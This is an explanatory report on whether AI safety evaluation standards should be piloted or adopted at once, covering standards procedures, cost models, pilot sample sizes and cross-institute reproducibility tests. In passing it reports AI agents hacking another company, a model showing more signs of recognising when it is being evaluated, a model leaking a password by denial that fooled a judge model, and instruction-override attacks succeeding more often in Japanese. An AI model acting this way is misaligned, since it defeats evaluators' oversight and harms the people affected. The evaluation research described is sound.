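# Piloting and phased adoption of AI safety evaluation standards

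## What an AI safety evaluation standard is and how a draft becomes one

An AI safety evaluation standard is a shared document that sets rules for testing or assessing the safety of an AI system, and often a threshold for an acceptable result. Most standards now in preparation have no earlier standard to copy, so drafters often try a draft first with a few developers (organisations that build AI models), a few deployers (organisations that use AI applications in their own products or work) or a single market. A time-limited trial of this kind is called a pilot. Phased adoption means applying the requirements in steps.

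A draft standard might require an outside evaluator to test a new model before release. This requirement is easy to agree to but hard to carry out, because nobody yet knows how much access, time and skill the evaluator needs. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a similar requirement, committing the developers who sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the code does not specify what that means in practice.

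An evaluator's access can be divided into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the model's internal activations. Deeper access lets evaluators find dangerous capabilities that questioning alone misses, but it also gives them more material they could leak.

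The code does set a minimum time of 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. But the longer period ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluator has in effect tested a different model from the one released. Evaluator skill is the least settled issue. Charnock and colleagues assume the same staffing for every time frame.

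Developers also hedge with the word "appropriate" at an earlier step, when deciding whether an outsider tests at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry-supported non-profit whose members build the most capable models, describes how those firms use outside assessments "where appropriate".

### The documents and the people behind them

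The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard narrowly, as a document that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use and has been agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Roberts and Ziosi adopt that definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, but also observe that industry groups and government institutes now publish documents that often work like standards without having gone through any such procedure. In the broad sense, evaluation standards include both kinds of document.

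A standards body is an organisation, such as ISO or the European pair CEN and CENELEC, that issues standards through a formal consensus procedure. A harmonised standard is a European standard with a legal effect: once the EU has cited it, the law presumes that whoever follows it complies with the matching legal requirements. A code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out one accepted way to meet legal duties before formal standards exist. (ISO also uses the phrase for one type of international standard, which is a different thing.)

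A third-party evaluator, or external evaluator, is a tester that neither built nor deployed the system. That alone does not make an evaluator independent, since many are paid by the developers they test or sell them other services. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work, covering access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. Those conditions are AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

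A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a way of scoring the answers, so that people can compare models. People use this and related terms inconsistently, which can cost money. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests and "testing run" for the whole exercise. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, warns that others call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". A draft criterion (a requirement that is not yet final) to "carry out an evaluation" could therefore mean an afternoon of computing or weeks of work.

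### Standards for a procedure and standards for a result

A procedure standard specifies who tests a system, what access they have, and what they report afterwards, while a result standard specifies what the system has to achieve, such as a score below some limit on a test of how far it helps with making a weapon. A developer that runs the required test and reports it honestly complies fully with a procedure standard, even if it then releases a dangerous model. A result standard can prevent this, but only if the test measures the right thing and someone can justify the limit.

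Most current drafts deal with procedure. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for how developers report the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the draft it is preparing on AI testing will give organisations a general framework rather than focus on specific test methods.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks, sees ISO as setting objectives and benchmark makers as turning them into metrics. It argues that only repeated measurement can show whether a language model meets an objective, because the model gives varying answers to the same input. An engineer, it says, can approve a bridge from its plans because the bridge stays the same from one car to the next. The argument seems right, though MLCommons has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

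Result standards also become less useful over time. The international network's guidance warns evaluators about "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart, and about models trained on the test items. Keeping the items secret helps with the second problem, though perhaps less than hoped. Dave and colleagues simulated the market for AI models, with language models playing the companies and regulators in some runs, and switched the benchmarks from public to private items. The gap between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks and widened on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to test in the real world.

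### From topic to review

A draft usually passes through eight steps, and the decision-makers change along the way. At any step, someone can object that a criterion requires more money, staff, time or disclosure than its safety benefit justifies.

| Step | Who decides | Where cost comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic choice | A standards committee, or an agency such as NIST for its own drafts | Is anyone willing to pay for the experts? |
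| Draft | A working group of experts | Members argue for narrower tests or less access |
| Comment | Outsiders write in; the drafters choose what to accept | Companies and trade groups object in writing |
| Pilot | The organiser and the volunteers who take part | Participants can count hours and computing bills |
| Revision | The drafters | They cut a criterion, loosen it or attach conditions |
| Adoption | Members of the standards body vote; lawmakers, buyers or developers then choose whether to use the text | Is compliance worth its price? |
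| Phased application | Lawmakers, regulators or buyers | Companies ask for later dates and exemptions |
| Review | The committee that owns the standard | Users report what compliance cost them |

Before drafting begins, a proposal for a new ISO standard goes to a three-month vote among the national standards bodies on the relevant committee. It needs a simple majority of the participating members, and at least five of them must support it and name experts to do the work. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, standards bodies generally require proposers to show that the standard meets a need, fits the body's scope and has the necessary resources.

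A working group then writes working drafts, which can circulate until the experts are satisfied, according to an ISO handbook (2020). The parent committee then either takes the text through an optional further round of its own or sends it straight to the enquiry stage, where national bodies vote and comment.

Agencies can invite comment much earlier. NIST circulated an outline of its standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) before drafting the text, and the Frontier Model Forum replied with *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). At this stage, a company can object to the cost of a criterion while the standard is still an outline, which is far easier to change than a text that dozens of national bodies have already negotiated.

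The formal ISO/IEC procedure has preliminary, proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication stages, none of which is a trial on real systems. The closest thing to a pilot is the Technical Specification, a separate type of document that ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or agreement is not yet possible. People can use it at once and send feedback, and it may later become a full standard. Otherwise, anyone who wants a pilot has to organise one alongside the formal procedure, which is already slow. Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months for an ISO standard. They conclude that the traditional standards bodies should stick to well-established problems and leave new test methods to faster organisations.

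Cost is a concern for evaluators as well as developers. The international network's guidance describes third-party evaluators as often short of resources, and leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing still counts as good practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a related open question from a meeting on evaluation practice: which measures evaluators should put first, given limited money, people and time. If drafters demand the most thorough test available, few evaluators may have the resources to run it.

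Review is currently the weakest step. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) finds no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. Lane also expects that AI standards will often come out after the technology is already on the market. A committee that reopens a standard after some years will therefore have complaints and anecdotes, but little evidence of whether the standard made anything safer.

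### Three things called a pilot

People use the word "pilot" for trials that answer quite different questions.

A trial of a measurement method checks whether the method works. For example, several evaluators might run the same test on the same model and compare their scores. If the scores differ widely, a threshold based on that test means little, however reasonable it looks. The trial does not show whether a requirement based on the test would be workable for companies.

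In a trial of criteria on real systems, a few developers or deployers try to meet the draft as written. The organisers learn how long it took, what staff had to disclose and which sentences companies interpreted differently. This kind of trial could show whether 20 business days is enough for the pre-release test. Participants are usually volunteers, so the organisers may learn little about companies that would rather not take part.

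Some trials test the process of drafting standards. The clearest example is NIST's AI Standards Zero Drafts project, announced in March 2025. NIST picks a topic with public input, releases a concept paper or outline, collects comments, and writes and revises a draft. It then proposes the draft to a standards body, which will probably change it again. Dunietz, the NIST official who leads the project, calls this "pre-standardization" in the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* and says its two aims are speed and a wider range of contributors. Two of the four topics first offered went ahead. By the end of July 2026, the one on documenting models and datasets had reached a first public draft, and the one on testing was still an outline.

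That is sixteen months of work before the formal process, which takes 18 to 36 months, can begin. The project saves time only if a good draft speeds up the committees enough to make up for those months, and neither draft has gone far enough yet to show whether it does. Success would be evidence about drafting, not about whether the tests in the draft work.

### Phasing by date, size, system and market

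Requirements can also arrive in steps, and the pre-release test shows what each way of dividing them involves.

Phasing by date gives everyone the same duty from a set day, or a light duty now and a heavier one later. The EU's AI Act staggers its obligations this way. This gives evaluators time to hire and train, but models released in the meantime don't have to be tested. Phasing by company size starts with large developers, because the fixed cost of an evaluation is harder for a small firm to bear. But how dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, and the developer's revenue or headcount is only a rough guide to that.

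Phasing by type of system targets capability directly. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that could be used for this, although they offer them as descriptions, not as a timetable. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A significant jump in capability would call for grey-box access and substantial information, and a step-change would call for white-box access and comprehensive information. But someone has to judge the size of the jump to choose the access level before the outside evaluator arrives, when only the developer's own staff are likely to have tested the model.

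Phasing by market means starting in one country or one sector, such as hospitals, which limits the damage if the criteria turn out to be flawed. The practice may not then spread to other markets. Roberts and Ziosi see considerable doubt about whether companies will apply European AI standards outside Europe.

### Why safety standards need an outside push

Companies adopt compatibility standards, such as those for railway gauges and plugs, because they lose business if their equipment doesn't work with other companies' equipment. Safety standards mostly deal with externalities, which are harms such as pollution that fall on someone other than the party causing them. A developer that skips outside testing still has a working model, releases it sooner and keeps more of its secrets. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that such safety standards typically need an incentive from regulation, commerce or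 reputation.

In 50 interviews, AI standards experts described take-up of international AI standards as low. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, was among the exceptions. No public dataset records who has adopted which standard, so the interviewees' impression is hard to check.

Law is the most direct way to get a standard adopted. Legislators can make a standard compulsory by writing it into a statute, or leave it voluntary and attach a benefit to following it, as the EU does with the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards.

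A large customer can do the same job by refusing to deal with suppliers that lack a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work well for general-purpose AI, because its customers are spread over so many sectors that few have enough influence to insist on one. Their interviewees added that models change constantly, so a certificate might lose its value soon after it is issued. MLCommons is more hopeful and points to the New Car Assessment Program, which publishes crash-test ratings. In one large market, the share of cars with five stars rose from negligible to more than 86% over several decades. But car buyers are protecting themselves, whereas a business choosing a chatbot has little selfish reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Pressure from buyers should therefore work better for reliability, which affects them directly, than for catastrophic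 misuse.

AEF-1 relies on reputation for now. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, has published how it applies AEF-1. It takes no funding that depends on its findings, and it asks developers for versions of a model without the safety filters. Developers can mark confidential business information for redaction, but not unfavourable results. If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. That last commitment gives developers some reason to grant generous access, but does not oblige them to grant any.

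## Arguments for piloting first and for adopting at once

Once a draft standard exists, someone has to decide whether companies must follow it. In the case of the pre-release test, which gives an outside evaluator 20 business days with a new model, drafters could try it with a few volunteer developers and wait for the results. Lawmakers could instead require it of every large developer now and fix it later, or require a lighter version while the pilot runs. Supporters of outside testing disagree about which to choose, mostly because they differ on how much damage would come from a bad criterion and how much from another year without any.

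### Pilot first

The first argument for waiting is that nobody can measure well what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few tasks that could establish an upper limit. If a standard had required extra safeguards for models with time horizons above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether they applied to this model.

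Tests can also become outdated almost immediately. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run cost about $50. A standard with a limit based on that test would have needed rewriting within the year.

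The case for piloting first depends on lock-in as well as immature science, because a bad first version might otherwise be easy to correct. Companies hire staff and build tools around a requirement, evaluators make a living from the test it names, and legislators move on to other things. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make testing compulsory for any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but only a joint resolution of Congress could bring it into force. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, the rule would not cover those models until Congress acted.

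A requirement may also create a queue for assessors. The newsletter amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The worry is reasonable, because a new developer could run out of money while waiting. A pilot would show how many days of skilled work each assessment takes, before any release depended on one.

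One argument for piloting first is that a bad test could falsely reassure people. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can yet reliably judge a model's future dangers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes their fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". They object that case-by-case approval would fail to halt dangerous development, so they want more than for regulators to take their time. But if they are right that nobody can yet judge these dangers reliably, a premature pass mark could be worse than none.

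### Require now and revise later

The argument for adopting standards at once is that the models are already in use, and some have already done damage. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) connects the incident with a run of new bills in Congress. A pilot does nothing about a developer that declines to join, and it cannot hold one that later changes its mind. Participants in METR's pilot with frontier developers, for example, kept the right to leave.

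Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same point about self-regulation in general, arguing that even if most companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on how fast the whole industry advances. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government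 could block a release, or even an internal training run, through a defined administrative process.

Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before increasing capabilities further. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

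Some of this already exists as a kind of pilot with one participant. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting each new model do research on improving future models. Lawmakers can learn little from this about a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cost far more and might affect companies' schedules quite differently. Experience with embedded evaluators is more informative. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of employees, because developers have intellectual property to protect and find the arrangement expensive and annoying. Drafters can use this finding, which did not require delaying a law.

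Critics object to different parts of the outline. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that the capability measures needed for blocking models do not exist yet, as Amodei concedes, so nobody could enforce the limits. This is a good objection to blocking models above a threshold, but a much weaker one to making companies assess risks and admit testers, which they can do with imperfect measures. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write a rule on risk reports that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. That seems right, and waiting for a pilot wouldn't help much, because unwilling companies tend not to volunteer.

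Others doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI points out that the company has backed only one federal bill, its own draft from October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, that draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This is a reason to watch Anthropic's lobbying, but it doesn't affect whether mandatory testing is a good idea.

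Speed is another argument for adopting at once. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow to act. If lawmakers take years to act anyway, a pilot that has to finish before they start lengthens the delay. Governments may also intervene before a standard is ready, and a developer that dislikes an untested criterion might dislike an improvised order even more. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

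### Require a provisional version while the pilot runs

Apart from its rigid threshold, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is an example of the compromise. It would require the Department of Energy to begin testing within 90 days of enactment and would bar developers above the threshold from deploying a model without taking part. The department would then use what it learned to plan a permanent system of oversight. By October 2026, Congress had not passed this or any other federal AI law.

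A provisional version of the pre-release test might require developers to admit an evaluator for ten days and publish the report, with no pass mark. It might lapse after 18 months unless lawmakers renewed it. Nobody could opt out, so the organisers would hear from reluctant companies too. Without a pass mark, a poor test could waste money but couldn't block a safe model, and its results would be harder to mistake for a certificate of safety.

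Provisional rules tend to stay in place, which is the lock-in problem again and the reason for the expiry date. They can also reduce the pressure to go further. A government that already has a light requirement in force may never adopt the heavier one that the pilot was meant to prepare. Still, this position answers the main objection from supporters of each of the other positions, since it leaves no year without a requirement and does not make the untested text permanent.

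### A break-even rule

A simple inequality shows what the disagreement turns on. Pilot first if

p · d · L > H · T + C

Here p is the chance that the draft has a serious defect, d the chance that the pilot finds it, and L the loss from adopting the defective draft. H is the harm per month without the requirement, T the months of delay, and C the cost of the pilot. Adopting at once leads to an average loss of p·L. Piloting first reduces that loss to p·(1 − d)·L, because the pilot misses some defects, but adds H·T in harm and C in expenses. The left side of the inequality is therefore the average loss that the pilot prevents, and the right side is the harm and expense that it adds.

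The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, with p = 0.4, d = 0.5, L = 100, T = 12 and C = 2.

| | H = 1 | H = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss the pilot prevents (p·d·L) | 20 | 20 |
| Price of piloting (H·T + C) | 12 + 2 = 14 | 24 + 2 = 26 |
| Better choice | Pilot first | Adopt now |

The answer changes at H = 1.5. Nobody knows the monthly harm from missing safety tests to within a factor of two, so the rule will rarely settle a real case, but it does help people find out what they disagree about. Someone who says "revise later" is claiming that L is small because lawmakers will notice a bad criterion and fix it, while someone who worries about lock-in thinks L is large. H should include only the harm that the requirement would prevent, which may be much less than all the harm that AI does.

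A shorter pilot can change the result. With H = 2 and a six-month pilot, the loss from piloting falls from 26 to 14, and the pilot is worthwhile as long as its chance of finding the defect stays above 35%. Delays can also last longer than planned, as when the EU postponed some AI Act duties, and each extra month adds H to the loss.

The same calculation can include the provisional requirement, again with H = 2 and a 12-month pilot, assuming that the requirement prevents half the monthly harm. Adopting the full draft at once gives an average loss of 40. Piloting with nothing in force gives a loss of 46, made up of 20 for undetected defects, 24 for harm and 2 for the pilot. Having the provisional requirement in force during the pilot halves the harm to 12, which reduces the loss to 34 plus any damage the requirement itself does. This is the best of the three options if that damage is below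 6, which might well be true of a requirement without a pass mark.

### What a small pilot misses

The value of d depends heavily on how many companies take part. Suppose that a share q of all companies would run into some problem with the draft, for instance that their contracts forbid them to show an outsider the model's training data. If the organisers choose n companies at random, the chance that none of them has the problem is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest share that a clean pilot leaves open at 95% confidence:

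q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the 17 participants in a pilot reports a problem, the problem could still affect up to about 16% of the companies that will have to comply, at 95% confidence and assuming the participants are a random sample. With 4 participants, the upper limit is about 53%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 participants.

These figures assume a large population. If only eight developers build frontier models and four of them take part, a clean result rules out, at the same confidence, that four or more of the eight have the problem, but not that three do. Three of eight is 38%, which is lower than 53%, but it would still be serious if three frontier developers could not comply.

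The invented d of 0.5 is about right for a very small pilot. Four randomly chosen companies have a 51% chance of including at least one that has a problem affecting 16% of the population. With 17 companies, the chance is 95%. Raising d to 0.95 in the break-even rule, with H = 2, increases the left side from 20 to 38. That exceeds 26, so the larger pilot is worth running, unlike the smaller one. It would still be worthwhile even if it cost up to seven times as much.

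All of this assumes that participants are chosen at random, but pilots usually rely on volunteers. A company is more likely to volunteer if it has spare staff, tidy records and a good opinion of the organisers, and such companies are also less likely to have trouble with the draft. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 30% of companies lack the staff to comply and that these are a third as likely to volunteer as the rest. They would make up 12.5% of volunteers. A pilot with 17 randomly chosen companies would miss the problem about once in 400 times, compared with about once in ten for a pilot with 17 volunteers. If understaffed companies never volunteer, a pilot of any size will miss the problem.

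Small, unrepresentative samples can affect the tests themselves as well as the trials of criteria. METR bases its time horizons partly on how long humans take to do the same tasks as the AI models. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that these humans were a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

### How systems change during a pilot

A pilot that begins in January and reports in December describes the models available in January. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length of task that models can handle grows roughly tenfold during a one-year pilot. METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, which would mean growth of a little over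 threefold in a year. To keep the change that small at the newer rate, the organisers would have to finish in about six months. For an ISO standard that takes 18 months, the increase would be 32-fold if the trend held that long.

A tenfold increase in task length does not mean a tenfold increase in danger, or even in usefulness. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while ordinary work is messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But drafters also have to consider how models perform on their tests, where the change is clear. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the UK AISI test network, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded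 every time.

Models can also become harder to test reliably. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. If so, a criterion that worked in the pilot could stop working a few months later without any drop in scores.

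A year-long pilot of a score limit may be out of date on the day it ends. A pilot's findings about procedure, such as whether 20 business days is enough, should hold for longer, although more complex tasks will eventually need more time. Drafters would do better to pilot the procedure and leave the limit in an annex that is quick to amend.

Delay may also do more harm per month the longer it lasts. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week review of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The break-even rule treats H as constant. If H climbs steadily from 1 to 2 over the twelve months, the harm adds up to 18, the total loss from piloting reaches 20, and waiting loses its advantage in the first column of the table. Whether harm rises with capability is much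 less certain than the capability trend.

### How to tell whether a standard works

Piloting first and revising later both depend on someone being able to tell whether the criteria did any good. Lane found no agreed method for this and proposes borrowing one from the evaluation of social programmes. That method has long been used in fields such as development aid, but nobody has yet applied it to standards of any kind, including AI standards.

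The method starts with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the intervention should lead to its goal. Lane divides it into inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals. For the pre-release test, the inputs would be the experts' time and existing research, the activities would be drafting and consultation, and the output would be the published standard. The outcome would be that developers give evaluators their 20 days, and the goal would be that fewer dangerous models reach the public. Standards bodies control only the inputs, activities and outputs, and Lane warns that counting these doesn't measure impact. Even adoption is hard to observe, so Lane suggests rough signs of it such as download counts, citations and surveys.

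The evaluator then needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Suppose that developers in a pilot went from fixing 30% of serious flaws before release to fixing 50% a year later. If similar developers outside the pilot went from 30% to 45% over the same year, perhaps because everyone had better tools, the standard added only 5 percentage points, not 20. If the outside developers had fallen to 20%, it would have added 30. The right comparison may also be a group using a different standard rather than none.

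Better tools are a confounding factor, something other than the standard that changes the result. A frightening incident or a new law could be another. Many AI products also follow several standards at once, so it is difficult to credit any one of them. Volunteers skew the comparison too, because they probably fixed more flaws than other companies to begin with. Lane's remedy is to compare how much each group changed instead of where each ended up. That works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard, which is doubtful if the volunteers are also the companies improving fastest.

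Another method that Lane lists compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, which some of the proposed laws would create. According to amuseonx, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Researchers could in principle compare companies on either side of this cutoff, though there may be only one or two near it.

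Lane accepts that evaluation will sometimes be impossible, because there are too few cases, too many confounding factors or too much similarity between the cases. Evaluating standards for frontier models could easily run into all three problems. Lane's worked examples are about linking records in schools, courts and hospitals, where there are thousands of organisations to compare. The goals in those examples are innovation and trust more than preventing rare disasters. A standard meant to stop an event that has never happened may show no measurable effect for years, whether or not it works.

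If every developer has to comply on the same day, evaluators have no comparison group for measuring the requirement's effects. Lawmakers could create one by delaying the requirement by six months for half of the developers, preferably chosen by lot. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* quotes Lane calling for "the ability to experiment and find out what works". Lane also advises evaluators to start collecting data before an intervention begins. For the pre-release test, that means recording how many serious flaws developers catch on their own now, before a pilot or a law changes how they work.

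## Tests of whether different evaluators get the same result

A pass mark is fair only if a model's score depends very little on who ran the test. Suppose a standard requires 95% on a safety test, and two competent evaluators give the same model 93% and 97%. A developer that hires the stricter evaluator has to delay its release, so developers would soon learn to hire the more lenient one.

Repeatability is how closely the results match when the same team or a different one reruns the same test on the same system, though measurement specialists often call agreement between teams reproducibility. Validity is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A test that graded medical advice by its length would be repeatable but not valid. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes construct validity, whether a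 test captures the intended concept, from external validity, whether the results hold up outside test conditions.

The EU's code of practice requires model evaluations to be externally valid and reproducible. Checking whether a result repeats is much easier than checking validity, because it only takes another run. To check validity, evaluators need something to compare the scores with, such as a record of real harm, and no such record exists for the gravest risks.

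### Three institutes and one maths test

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same open model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then called, wanted to practice joint testing more than to learn about the model, so it accepted saturated benchmarks. The teams met weekly, recorded their settings and used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect.

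One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Singapore still got 89.9%, 6.5 points below the US. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing, the step in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to different limits on how much the model could write. Once they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

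A hypothetical pass mark of 95% would have led to these verdicts:

| Test | Score | 95% range | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, first result | 89.9% | 88.3–91.5% | Clear fail |
| Singapore, after alignment | 96.2% | 95.2–97.2% | Pass |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 93.6–96.0% | Fail, but too close to call |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 95.4–97.4% | Pass |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and a score p on n problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.6 points for the UK institute's score and 0.5 for the US institute's, the same as the margins they published. Those margins are therefore probably single standard errors, and a 95% range extends about twice as far on each side.

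The UK's model would have failed by three or four problems out of 1,319. Drafters can handle such a near miss by requiring a retest whenever the range includes the pass mark. Singapore's first result is more worrying because its whole range lies well below 95%. The range accounts for luck in which problems the test includes, but not for a fault in the scoring. A developer would have seen a clear fail, with no sign that the model deserved credit for about 83 more answers.

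Faults of this kind usually lower a model's score. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, where the model must score below a limit to pass, the same fault would make a dangerous model look safe, and its developer would have little reason to complain.

Singapore's team could compare its result with two others, which an evaluator working alone on an unreleased model could not do. Only Singapore's published figure changed, though, and teams that investigate an outlier until it agrees with the other results won't find a mistake they all share. The institutes suggested that evaluators commit to a method before they see any results (preregistration) and agree in advance how to report negative results.

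The teams also tried SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives. This time they varied the prompts on purpose. The UK gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3%. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5%. The US had the model reason step by step, spent more time on detailed instructions and got 82.7%.

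The results differed even though nobody had made a mistake, so debugging would not have made them match. The UK's figure is closer to what a casual user might get, and the US figure is closer to what the model can do when someone makes an effort. Under a criterion of "at least 80% on SQuAD2.0", the model would pass in the US test and fail in the UK one, unless the criterion also specified the prompts or how much effort the evaluator had to make.

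### When someone has to judge the answer

Many safety tests require a judgement about whether a reply is harmful, unlike maths problems, which have one right answer. Evaluators increasingly give this job to another language model, known as a judge model, because people are slow and expensive.

The network's next exercise, which ran up to February 2025, compared judge models with people. Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that the institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model and then people judged every reply. They disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

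The errors could be heavily one-sided. Japan's institute examined 400 replies from each model in detail. Its annotators found 81 of one model's replies unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. The judge never rejected a reply that the annotators had accepted. The annotators accepted 80% of the first model's replies, while the judge accepted 90%. With a pass mark of 85%, that model would have failed by the annotators' count but passed by the judge's.

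The judge most often missed replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In one French test, a model had to keep a password secret. It declined to reveal the password but then said that the password was not "Delta012", which was the actual password. The judge wrongly concluded that the model had kept the secret.

Human evaluators were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their own verdicts when they saw the same reply again. Telugu had only one annotator. The French and English annotators reached opposite conclusions about two similar answers on disabling copyright protection because they differed on how much detail makes an answer usable. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' replies.

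Japan's institute found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. Passing in one language is therefore weak evidence of safety in another, which matters for standards that start in one market and then spread. Translating the test isn't enough. The English prompts asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds innocent. Another prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

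### Agents

Evaluators have much more to disagree about when they test agents, which are AI systems that take a series of steps and use tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise on agents in which nine of the network's ten members took part, all but the US.

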